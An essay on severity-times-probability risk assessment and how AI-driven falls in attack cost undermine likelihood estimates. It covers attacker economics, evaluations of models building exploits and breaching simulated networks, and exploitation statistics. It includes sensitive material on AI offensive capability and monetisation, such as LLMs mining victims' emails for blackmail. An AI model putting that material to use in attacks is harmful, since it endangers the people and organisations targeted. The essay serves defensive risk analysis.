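# Severity-times-probability risk frameworks when AI makes attacks cheap

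## What severity times probability means, and where the probability comes from

Risk assessment means working out which dangers deserve attention first. A common method multiplies severity, which is how much harm an event would do, by the probability that it will happen. Governments use versions of the method to compare floods with pandemics, engineers use it to assess nuclear reactors, and companies use it to decide which software vulnerabilities to fix first. It works fairly well for accidents and bad weather. It is harder to apply to deliberate attacks, because the probability of an attack depends on how much money and effort it takes, and artificial intelligence (AI) is reducing both.

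The product of severity and probability is the expected loss. An organisation that faces several possible events adds the products up:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of event 1 over some period, often a year, x₁ is the harm it would do, and so on down the list. Suppose a firm owns one warehouse. Each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire that destroys £50 million of buildings and stock, and a one-in-two chance of a theft that costs £100,000. Each risk has an expected loss of £50,000 a year. An insurer that covers many thousands of such warehouses can treat the two risks as much the same, because its losses average out. The firm cannot, because a fire would put it out of business, while a theft would only give it a bad month.

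The likelihood term is the probability, p, that multiplies each severity. The term can also be a cruder substitute for a probability, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a rule to ignore any attack that needs rare skill.

A payroll example in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (enterprise risk management), published by the US standards institute NIST in 2025, uses the probability of an attack where it needs the probability of a successful one. A company polls its security leaders, who put the chance of an attack on the payroll system at 50 to 70 per cent, with a mean of 60. A successful attack would most likely cost $2.0 million, so the example calculates an expected loss of 0.6 × $2.0 million, or $1.2 million. This treats every attack as a success. In a nearby example about a database of health records, NIST multiplies a 70 per cent chance that a criminal group tries by a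 30 per cent chance that it succeeds, which gives 21 per cent. Applying the same 30 per cent to the payroll example would reduce the expected loss to $360,000.

Some risk analysts have long criticized multiplying severity by probability. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario yields a triplet (s, p, x) of description, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Kaplan and Garrick called "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". With a single scenario, the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, as it did for the warehouse. With many scenarios, adding the products gives only the average damage.

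They wanted analysts to keep the risk curve, which gives, for every level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The curve for the fire stays at 0.1 per cent up to £50 million, while the curve for the theft starts at 50 per cent and drops to zero past £100,000. The area under each curve is £50,000, but their shapes are clearly different.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations lack such numbers or do not trust the ones they have. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) contrasts quantitative analysis with qualitative assessment, which describes risks in words, such as "small" or bigger than another risk. The usual tool for organising these descriptions is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other.

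The UK government publishes one of the best-known risk matrices, which covers 95 risks, and explains it in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Severity runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Likelihood has five bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and above 25. A future pandemic sits in the catastrophic row with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent, which the government labels "High". Local bodies copy the scheme. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), for example, uses the same likelihood bands and grades its cells from Low to Critical.

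Likelihood labels mean different things on different scales. On the University of Massachusetts' *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale*, "High" means more than 75 per cent, and anything up to 25 per cent is "Negligible". The pandemic rated highly likely in Britain would therefore be rated negligible in Massachusetts, even if assessors in both places agreed on the facts.

Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. They can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and sometimes a higher rating to the smaller one. They perform worst when the frequent hazards are mild and the rare ones severe, as with petty thefts and fires, where using a matrix can lead to decisions worse than random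 ones.

The top probability band of the British grid is open-ended and starts at 25 per cent, so an event with a 30 per cent chance gets the same score as one with a 95 per cent chance. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that the band starts this low because every risk in the assessment is relatively unlikely. That is sensible for national disasters, but if many of the listed attacks became probable, the scale could not distinguish them from attacks with a 25 per cent chance.

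### Counting, modelling and asking experts

Probabilities come from historical data, simulations and expert opinion, according to the *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) by the US National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists.

The simplest way to estimate a probability is to count past events. A retailer that wants to know how often its website will fail for more than four hours can look up last year's failures. In NIST's example, the site failed four times for a total of 7.5 hours, and no failure lasted more than four hours. If one site's record is too short, analysts also use records from others. Kaplan and Garrick describe estimating how often a turbine will shut down unexpectedly. The analyst starts with the record of similar turbines in similar plants, then adjusts for this plant's own history using Bayes' theorem, the rule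 for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

Some events have no past cases to count. The river delta east of San Francisco supplies 60 per cent of the Los Angeles region's fresh water, and about 1,800 kilometres of fragile levees and channels there protect farmland that lies below sea level. An earthquake could breach the levees, draw in salt water and cut the supply for as long as nine months. This has never happened, but an analyst can still estimate its probability from parts that engineers partly understand, such as how hard the ground would shake and how much shaking a levee can survive. The National Research Council thought this chain of events was about as hard to analyse as terrorism.

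When neither records nor models can supply a probability, analysts ask people who know the subject, as in the payroll poll. The resulting figure looks like a measurement but is a judgement. The FAIR Institute, which promotes numerical methods for cyber risk, quotes a footnote from an older NIST handbook in *Fixing NIST 800-30*. According to the footnote, the handbook's "likelihood" is a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and expert judgement, not a likelihood in the statistical sense.

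Kaplan and Garrick accepted assigning a probability without enough data to measure a frequency, provided the two ideas are kept apart. A frequency is the measurable result of repeated trials, while a probability is a degree of belief. They defined the scale of belief using a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Saying that an event has probability 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. An analyst without enough data, they argued, can do nothing else "but use probability". Their argument is good and holds for attacks too, but it also means that the probability is only as good as the evidence behind the belief.

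### Storms and attackers

A sea wall changes how much damage a storm does to a town, but not how often storms arrive. Storm frequency does shift for other reasons, such as a warming climate, but a long record of past storms remains a fair guide to the next few years.

Attackers decide whether to attack based on what the attack would cost, what it would bring in and how likely they are to get caught. A simple cost model can make this calculation exact. If an attack becomes cheaper, more people will find it worth trying, and counts of earlier attacks will not reflect the change. If the defender protects one target, another becomes relatively more attractive. The National Research Council concluded that the probability of a terrorist threat changes as the defender hardens targets, and therefore rejected simply multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence.

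Official methods estimate the likelihood of attacks differently from that of other events. According to NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, assessors typically judge the likelihood of an attack from the adversary's intent, capability and targeting, and the likelihood of other events from historical evidence and similar data. The Cabinet Office uses a similar method. Departments estimate the likelihood of storms and accidents from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh intent against capability and the vulnerability of the target, convert the result to a percentage, and plot it on the same matrix. On the 2026 matrix, deliberate disruption of British space systems is in the same cell as severe space weather and a spell of heavy snow.

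The three percentages may have been estimated with equal care, but some will go out of date sooner than others. The UK government assesses accidents and natural hazards over the next five years but attacks over only the next two, because malicious threats "can change much more quickly". A capability score partly measures how scarce a skill is, and the government notes in the same guide that AI can automate cyber attacks and make them easier to launch.

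Analysts disagree about whether to assign probabilities to attackers' actions. The National Research Council found some who accept the practice when the scenario is narrow enough, others who would replace it with game theory (the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices), and a group of US defence advisers who held that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has not yet occurred. The council advised looking for alternatives to fixed probabilities, including models that update the probability as the defender observes what attackers do. That seems right, because a probability can express a degree of belief about a burglar just as it can about a storm, and the danger lies in failing to update it.

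### A flaw in Windows

Much of the evidence about cheap attacks comes from software, which has its own vocabulary. Suppose a dental practice had a Windows computer at its front desk in the spring of 2017. The part of Windows that shares files between computers contained a mistake that let an outsider run programs on the machine. A flaw that somebody could use to break a system's security is called a vulnerability. This one is listed as CVE-2017-0144 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and people in the trade call any entry in it a CVE. Microsoft had released a repair, or patch, in March.

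An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. In May, criminals released WannaCry, a program that scrambled a computer's files and demanded money to restore them. It carried an exploit for this flaw so that it could spread from machine to machine. By then the flaw had certainly been "exploited in the wild", meaning that attackers had used it in real attacks.

Whether the dentist lost any files depended on whether the patch was installed and on exposure, which is whether and how an attacker can reach a system. A computer that offers file sharing to the whole internet is highly exposed. One behind a firewall is still at risk from an infected laptop on the same network. An attack that travels over networks can't reach a machine with no network connection, an example NIST uses.

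The dentist can check whether the computer has the vulnerability, whether it is patched and whether it is exposed. The risk also depends on facts about attackers, such as whether a working exploit exists and whether anyone will bother to use it. A likelihood term usually combines both kinds of facts, and AI most directly affects the ones about attackers.

### What collapses

Collapse here means that the likelihood term no longer helps anyone decide, often because attacks have become too likely or too hard to predict.

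Suppose a company has two vulnerabilities. An attack on its accounts would cost it £1 million but needs rare skill, so the assessor gives it a 2 per cent chance and an expected loss of £20,000. An attack on its booking page would cost £50,000 and is easy, so the assessor gives it a 60 per cent chance and an expected loss of £30,000. The company therefore repairs the booking page first. If AI tools make both attacks easy, the probabilities might rise to 90 per cent for the accounts and 95 per cent for the booking page, making the expected losses £900,000 and £47,500. The company would then repair the accounts first, just as it would if it ranked the two by severity alone.

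Four failures can spoil a likelihood term in this way or in related ones:

- Saturation: likelihood rises for almost every item, so it no longer separates urgent items from the rest.
- Base-rate drift: a likelihood learned from past attacks goes out of date because attackers' costs have changed.
- Correlated attacks: events that an assessor treats as independent share a cause, so multiplying their probabilities understates the risk.
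- Attacker response: the attacker changes target or method in reaction to the defender's choices.

Handbooks have covered most of this for years. NIST's 2012 guide uses the term "threat shifting" for attackers moving to a less protected target, describes the usefulness of any assessment as "bounded in time", and notes that several risks can materialise at once. While attackers' costs changed slowly, assessors could cope with these problems by redoing the assessment every so often.

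Five kinds of framework rely on a likelihood term that cheap attacks could make inaccurate. Vulnerability scores help companies decide which software flaws to patch first. Insider-threat models cover harm from people who already have legitimate access, such as employees. Biological threat models multiply the chances of getting through each stage of making and using a weapon. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer promises stronger safeguards. Each framework depends somewhere, often implicitly, on the assumption that attacks are expensive, require skill or are rare, so the same fall in cost can undermine all five at once.

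## How the cost of attacking sets the likelihood term

A criminal who attacks for money has to decide whether the attack will bring in more than it costs. If a break-in yields $10,000 and works half the time, an attempt brings in $5,000 on average. It pays at a cost of $2,000 and loses money at a cost of $20,000. In symbols, the attacker goes ahead when

p × G > C

where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, G is the gain from a success, and C is the cost of an attempt.

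The cost of an attack, C, includes money for tools and servers, skilled people's time, and the risk of arrest. An attacker who faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of prison, and would pay $500,000 to avoid it, should add $500 to the cost of every attempt, however cheap the software. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, also counts the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

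An attack breaks even when its success rate equals its cost C divided by its gain G. A $20,000 attack on a $100,000 target has to work at least one time in five, but a $100 attack on the same target has to work only one time in a thousand. For this reason Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that AI agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the same rule from the defender's side, that attacks stop being profitable once the chance of blocking them exceeds 1 − C/G. To make attacks on a $10,000 target unprofitable, a defence has to stop more than 80 per cent of attempts if each costs $2,000, and more than 99 per cent if each costs $100.

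A defender's likelihood term combines the probability that somebody attacks with the probability that the attack succeeds. The cost of attacking mainly affects the first probability. Herley reasoned that if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously, and the actual amount of spam would be surprisingly low. He called cost the "principal brake on attacker effort".

### Why most weak targets escaped

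Herley and his colleague Dinei Florêncio had earlier used this reasoning in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) to explain why most people ignored most security advice and came to little harm. In one survey, 90 per cent of respondents shared passwords across accounts, and 20 per cent had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users who lost control of an account each year below 5 per cent. If attackers always found the weakest link, that share should have been much higher.

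Florêncio and Herley explained that an attacker who targets millions of people needs to profit on average, and a trick that works on only a few of them may not be profitable. Suppose that 1 per cent of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1 per cent of people and the bank username for 1 per cent. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. If 100 attackers use the same trick, they all reach the same account and have to share the $100 in it, so each earns an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person tried. These percentages are illustrative, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. Careless users were safe because attackers could not cheaply tell them from careful ones. Florêncio and Herley wrote that all users can be sloppy as long as they are "sloppy in different ways".

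Attacks that need work on each victim face a similar obstacle. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, contrasts them with attacks such as mass emails, which cost almost the same however many people receive them. An attacker who works on each victim needs victims who are visibly much richer than average. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attempt in 20 has to pay off, the attacker needs a clue about 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everybody else.

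Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, applied the same reasoning to software. In their simple model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and building an exploit. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier, so attackers mostly left small programs alone. Carlini and colleagues argued that large language models could change this by finding simple flaws in obscure programs. The models could also search each victim's files for blackmail material, so attackers could study people closely while still reaching many of them. If they are right, users lose much of the protection that Florêncio and Herley described, which came from the expense of reading and guessing.

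### Why attackers kept using old exploits

Cost also affects how often attackers change their methods. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, assumed that a criminal who attacks computers in bulk pays a large sum once for an exploit and very little to keep using it. The income shrinks as owners patch their machines. The attacker does nothing new until that income has fallen far enough to justify paying for another exploit. With some simplifying assumptions, the best time to wait is

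T = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ)]

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the income from each compromised machine, and M is the number of machines that only the new exploit would reach. λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The attacker waits longer when the exploit is more expensive. If C falls far enough, the expression in square brackets drops to 1, its logarithm becomes zero, and the attacker has no reason to wait.

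Allodi and colleagues tested the model on attacks that the security company Symantec had detected on more than a million computers. They collected the data in 2013 and paired successive attacks on similar machines, giving 2.3 million observations. In about 20 per cent of the pairs 1,000 days apart, the attackers were still using the same exploit. Mass attackers also tended to use only one exploit for each version of a program. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had already found that an exploit lasted about two years before a new one replaced it. In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) reported that, for most types of software, 10 per cent of the vulnerabilities accounted for 90 per cent of attacks on a million internet users.

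Internet Explorer 7 was an exception. Attackers exploited two vulnerabilities in that version, which became public 98 days apart. The code for one exploit was mostly a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the extra exploit took almost no work to make. This is only one case, but it matches what the model predicts when exploits take little work to make.

Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence has other possible explanations, and the model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines came under attack. Perhaps only a few people could write working exploits, or criminals had trouble finding suppliers. But both explanations depend on scarcity, which AI that writes exploits would reduce. This also affects the advice Allodi and colleagues drew from their findings, that a defender could often filter out the one exploit in use instead of updating the whole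 program. Filtering works only while attackers find a second exploit too expensive to bother with.

### One thousand targets

An invented example shows the effect of falling costs. One attacker faces 1,000 targets. Ten large targets are worth $100,000 each to the attacker, 100 medium ones are worth $10,000 each, and 890 small ones are worth $1,000 each. Every attack has a 50 per cent chance of success, so an attempt brings in an average of $50,000 from a large target, $5,000 from a medium one and $500 from a small one. The table gives the average profit per attempt after costs.

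| Cost of an attack | Large target | Medium target | Small target | Targets worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $30,000 | −$15,000 | −$19,500 | 10 |
| $2,000 | $48,000 | $3,000 | −$1,500 | 110 |
| $100 | $49,900 | $4,900 | $400 | 1,000 |

When an attack costs $20,000, each of the ten large targets has a 50 per cent chance of suffering a successful attack and the other 990 targets have none. A defender responsible for all 1,000 can therefore use the likelihood term to decide to protect those ten and ignore the rest. At $2,000, the medium targets also have a 50 per cent chance. At $100, every target does, so the likelihood term no longer distinguishes between them.

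Severity still separates large targets from small ones, but the harm to a victim can be very different from the attacker's gain. A small target might be a clinic whose records would sell for $1,000 but whose closure would do $1 million of harm to its patients. When an attack costs $20,000, the clinic's expected loss is zero and it belongs at the bottom of the list. If the cost falls to $100, the clinic's expected loss rises to $500,000, ten times that of a large target.

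The attacker in the table knows what each target is worth. An attacker who could not tell the targets apart would have to rely on the average, $1,445 per attempt. If each attempt cost $2,000, this attacker would attack no one, not even the ten large targets, as happened with the dog owners. At $100 per attempt, the same attacker would make money on average.

### The four failures

The bottom row of the table shows saturation. Recalculating the probabilities does not remove it, because 50 per cent is already correct for every target. Correct probabilities do help the defender decide how large the budget should be. If the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, the total expected loss rises from $500,000 when attacks cost $20,000 to $1.445 million when they cost $100. Protecting the ten large targets prevents the whole loss at the higher attack cost, but only about a third of it at the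 lower one.

Recalculation works better for base-rate drift. A defender who kept records while attacks cost $20,000 would never have seen an attack on a medium target. If the cost then fell to $2,000, those records would give a likelihood of zero for 100 targets whose real likelihood was 50 per cent. Using the new cost in the decision rule corrects the error. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a related correction, which multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes and compares the results with and without AI.

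However, the defender has to know the new cost, and counting attacks is a poor way to discover it. The number of targets worth attacking stays at 110 as the cost falls from $4,900 to $510, then reaches 1,000 at $490. Real targets come in many more sizes, which would make the rise less abrupt, but the cost can still fall a lot while the number of attacks stays steady.

The table does not show whether attacks are correlated. If each of the 1,000 attacks succeeds or fails independently, the defender should expect about 500 break-ins and almost certainly fewer than 600. Suppose instead that all the targets run the same program, and the attacker's AI system has a 50 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in it. Then either every target falls or none does. The probability for each target is still 50 per cent and the average is still 500, but the chance of losing all 1,000 has risen from almost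 zero to 50 per cent. A company that used two of these systems as backups for each other might multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and put the chance of losing both at 25 per cent, when it is really 50. To correct this, the company needs the probability that both fail together, which a better estimate for each system would not provide.

High costs may not prevent this kind of loss either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers attacks on systems that many financial firms' AI agents share. These systems are well defended, and attacking them invites police attention and retaliation, so attackers seeking profit mostly choose easier targets. A state preparing to cause disruption hardly cares about the cost, and such attackers account for the worst outcomes.

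The remaining failure is that the likelihood estimate doesn't account for the attacker's response. Suppose the attacker has another way into the large targets, which works 40 per cent of the time and would bring in $40,000 on average. If it costs $60,000, the attacker won't use it, so blocking the usual method reduces the likelihood from 50 per cent to zero. If both methods cost $100, the attacker switches and the likelihood falls only to 40 per cent. The defender can recalculate after each change, but the new figure goes out of date once the defender acts on it and the attacker reacts. Game theorists deal with this by working out the attacker's best reply before choosing a defence.

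### Limits other than cost

However, attackers need more than cheap tools; they also need people, ways to turn access into money, and a willingness to risk prison. An attacker who could profit from all 1,000 targets may be able to handle only a few, and will choose the best ones first.

Herley's example was bank fraud. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves rely on "money mules", people who receive stolen money and send it on in a way that the bank cannot reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Stealing passwords was easy, but the supply of mules limited what thieves could do with the passwords.

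Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for AI's effects in more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found plenty of interest in generative AI but little disruption of the technical side of cybercrime, and unskilled criminals got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of coding assistants. They describe the boring work of administration, cashing out and dealing with customers as a key barrier to growth. Figures from the analysis company Chainalysis, reported in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, also suggest that attackers are limited by how much money they can collect. The number of attacks that ransomware gangs claimed rose by 50 per cent in 2025, while the payments Chainalysis traced fell from $892 million to about $820 million. Chainalysis expects the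 2025 figure to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments.

Suppose the attacker in the example can manage only 50 attacks a year. At $100 each, attacking any target would still be profitable, but the attacker will choose the ten large targets and 40 of the medium ones. If the choice among medium targets is arbitrary, the likelihood of a successful attack again rises with target size, from zero for a small target to 20 per cent for a medium one and 50 per cent for a large one. Attacking a small target would earn $400 but use up an attack that could earn $4,900 on a medium one, so the limit works like a higher cost. The limit also means that protecting some targets endangers others. If the defender made the large targets impossible to breach, all 50 attacks would go to medium targets, and the likelihood of a successful attack on each would rise to 25 per cent.

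The risk of arrest can have the same effect. If it adds $500 to the cost of each attempt, as in the earlier example, small targets would not be worth attacking even if the tools were free. How much this helps is uncertain, since Florêncio and Herley treated the risk of arrest for internet attackers as negligible.

The reply is right about the mechanism, but the limit has to hold for all attackers combined, and AI could bring in new ones. If attackers who break into the same target split the proceeds, newcomers will choose the large and medium targets until a share is worth less than the $500 that a small target brings in on average. That takes about 4,000 attempts, or 80 attackers making 50 each. With 100 attackers, even the small targets would be attacked, and the 110 large and medium targets would almost certainly be breached. The ranking can therefore survive a large increase in attackers,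 but not an unlimited one.

The likelihood term's ability to rank targets also depends on attackers choosing carefully. Chainalysis called ransomware gangs "highly opportunistic", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, because they attack exposed and badly configured systems as they find them. If the attacker with 50 attacks picked targets at random, every target would have a likelihood of 2.5 per cent. Attacks would be rare, but the likelihood term would be no better at ranking targets than it was at 50 per cent. A defender would learn more from checking which systems attackers can reach.

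AI may also loosen the limits on criminals. The disruption that Hughes and colleagues did find was mainly in logistics and automation, such as running fake social media accounts and writing the opening messages of frauds. This is close to the boring work that they say holds criminals back. The blackmail that Carlini and colleagues described would help criminals make money. They gave a language model the emails of employees at Enron, the collapsed energy company, and without human help it found evidence of an executive's affair with a colleague.

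Attackers who do not want money face fewer of these limits. A saboteur does not need money mules, and a government may protect a spy from arrest. The decision rule still applies to them if G stands for whatever they value, but defenders can rarely estimate that. Neither Herley's analysis nor his work with Florêncio covers such attackers.

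## How cheap AI has made attacks, and whether attacks have followed

Tests of AI models give some idea of what an attack now costs, but only records of real attacks can show whether attackers have responded. By late 2026, attacks in laboratory tests had become much cheaper. Lists of exploited flaws had grown much more slowly than the catalogue of known flaws, although British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September.

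### From finding flaws to building exploits

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it first released only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how well it and an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, could turn flaws in part of the Firefox web browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more attempts.

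The Firefox test was easier than attacking a real user. When Anthropic first ran the test with Opus 4.6, it explained that the test environment lacked some of a modern browser's protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage a flaw can do. The 181 successes therefore measure one stage of an attack. Mythos Preview separately built a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox, but Carlini and colleagues report this as a single case and give no success rate.

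They also ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in some 1,000 open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control of the program, on ten separate, fully patched programs. That is only about one success in 700 runs, but the attempts can be automated and repeated. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

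Anthropic was testing its own product, and sceptics suspected exaggeration. In June, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen standard tests, most of which measure exploit building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Some sceptics had seen results from an early version of the model, and others had relied on tests so easy that several models scored close to the maximum.

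Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and more searching finds more flaws with any model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity.

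Anthropic's earlier work with Opus 4.6 estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as building an exploit for it. The evidence of a jump in AI capability is strongest for exploit building, which was the more expensive stage. Attackers may have kept using old exploits partly because few people could write new ones, and that scarcity looks much less likely to last than it did in 2025.

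### Simulated networks

An exploit for one program is only part of a break-in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished AISI's range The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. Mythos Preview then became the first. It also solved another range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model AISI had tried failed all ten.

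AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI did not plant a way in for the models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the counts as twelve out of twelve for GPT-6.2 Astra and eleven out of eleven for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of a technical fault.

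The two successful models differed mainly in speed and cost. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The range was still easier to attack than a well-run company in some respects. It had automatic protection software but no security staff to watch for intruders and remove them. AISI had turned off one group of Windows defences for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions will do when a criminal asks for help. However, AISI thinks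 the models could do better with a larger budget or a human helper.

Models do worse against some real products. The security company Irregular tests them on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, using tasks graded from Easy to Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on Easy, Medium and Hard tasks, and that its successful runs were considerably cheaper. However, most Medium and Hard tasks remained unsolved, and neither model solved an Elite one. These limits offer little reassurance to defenders of ordinary networks, because attackers seldom need to break into the most difficult products.

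### What a success costs

The published price of a successful run can understate what it costs to find a flaw. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. One run, which cost less than $50, found a 27-year-old flaw, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. At $20 a run and one success in 1,000, that is $20,000, or 400 times the $50 figure.

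An attacker who would accept any flaw pays less for each one, because the same 1,000 runs produced several dozen other findings. If that means about 40, each finding cost around $500, not including the work of turning it into a finished exploit.

The two Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so a success on that network costs nearly the same as a run. A cost of $168 is close to the bottom row of the earlier table of 1,000 targets, where even the small targets were worth attacking. But it covers only the computing, not the risk of arrest or the work of turning access into money.

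A criminal also has to get a capable model without safeguards. Open-weight models make that easier because anyone can download and modify them, and some are very cheap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's prices for one long attempt at a cyber range, whether or not it succeeds. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that the models could solve reliably, the Anthropic models cost between $12.50 and $15 each and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

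Open models are behind the best closed ones, but AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. KBY Technologies puts the latest estimate at 4 to 6 months and reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to match today's best during 2027. Most criminals in 2026 were probably using weaker models than those that solved Zero Energy, which is one reason to expect attacks to lag behind the tests.

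### Exploited flaws in the first half of 2026

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) that is larger than the official one kept by the US cyber security agency CISA. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 additions between January and June, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months. Over the same period the number of newly published CVEs rose by 45 per cent. The number of newly exploited flaws was equal to 1.4 per cent of the number newly published, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023. This ratio is a rough measure, since many of the flaws that attackers begin to use are years old.

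Early exploitation was also flat. About 200 of the CVEs published in the half-year had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, against 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. If cheap AI had let attackers exploit new flaws in proportion to their number, this figure should have risen as more CVEs were published.

The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Faster attackers may explain part of the drop, but part may only reflect the larger number of new flaws in the catalogue, which makes a typical exploited flaw newer too. However, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9 to 23.4 per cent. If AI were driving a race to exploit flaws before publication, that share should have risen.

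VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, almost the same as the rate for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 0.7 and 2.2 per cent, but there is no sign that attackers favour flaws found with AI. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from its project with Mythos Preview. VulnCheck could trace 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one.

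VulnCheck concluded that the abilities of the latest models had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available", which is a fair comment on predictions of immediate disaster. Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview was a real advance is compatible with this, because it concerned what the model can do, while VulnCheck's concerned what attackers had done by June. Few attackers can have had access to anything comparable by then. The figures for AI-found flaws also come from researchers who report flaws so that they can be fixed. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to disclose it, so if the flaw ever reaches the list, it won't be labelled as found by AI.

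### What the lists leave out

A list of exploited vulnerabilities has one entry per flaw, however many organisations attackers use it against, so an attacker who uses AI to run an old exploit against ten times as many companies adds nothing to the list. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports how Talos, the research unit of the network equipment company Cisco, explains the slower rise in exploited flaws. Talos says attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they reuse the same ones. Allodi and colleagues' model of the work-averse attacker also predicts this reuse.

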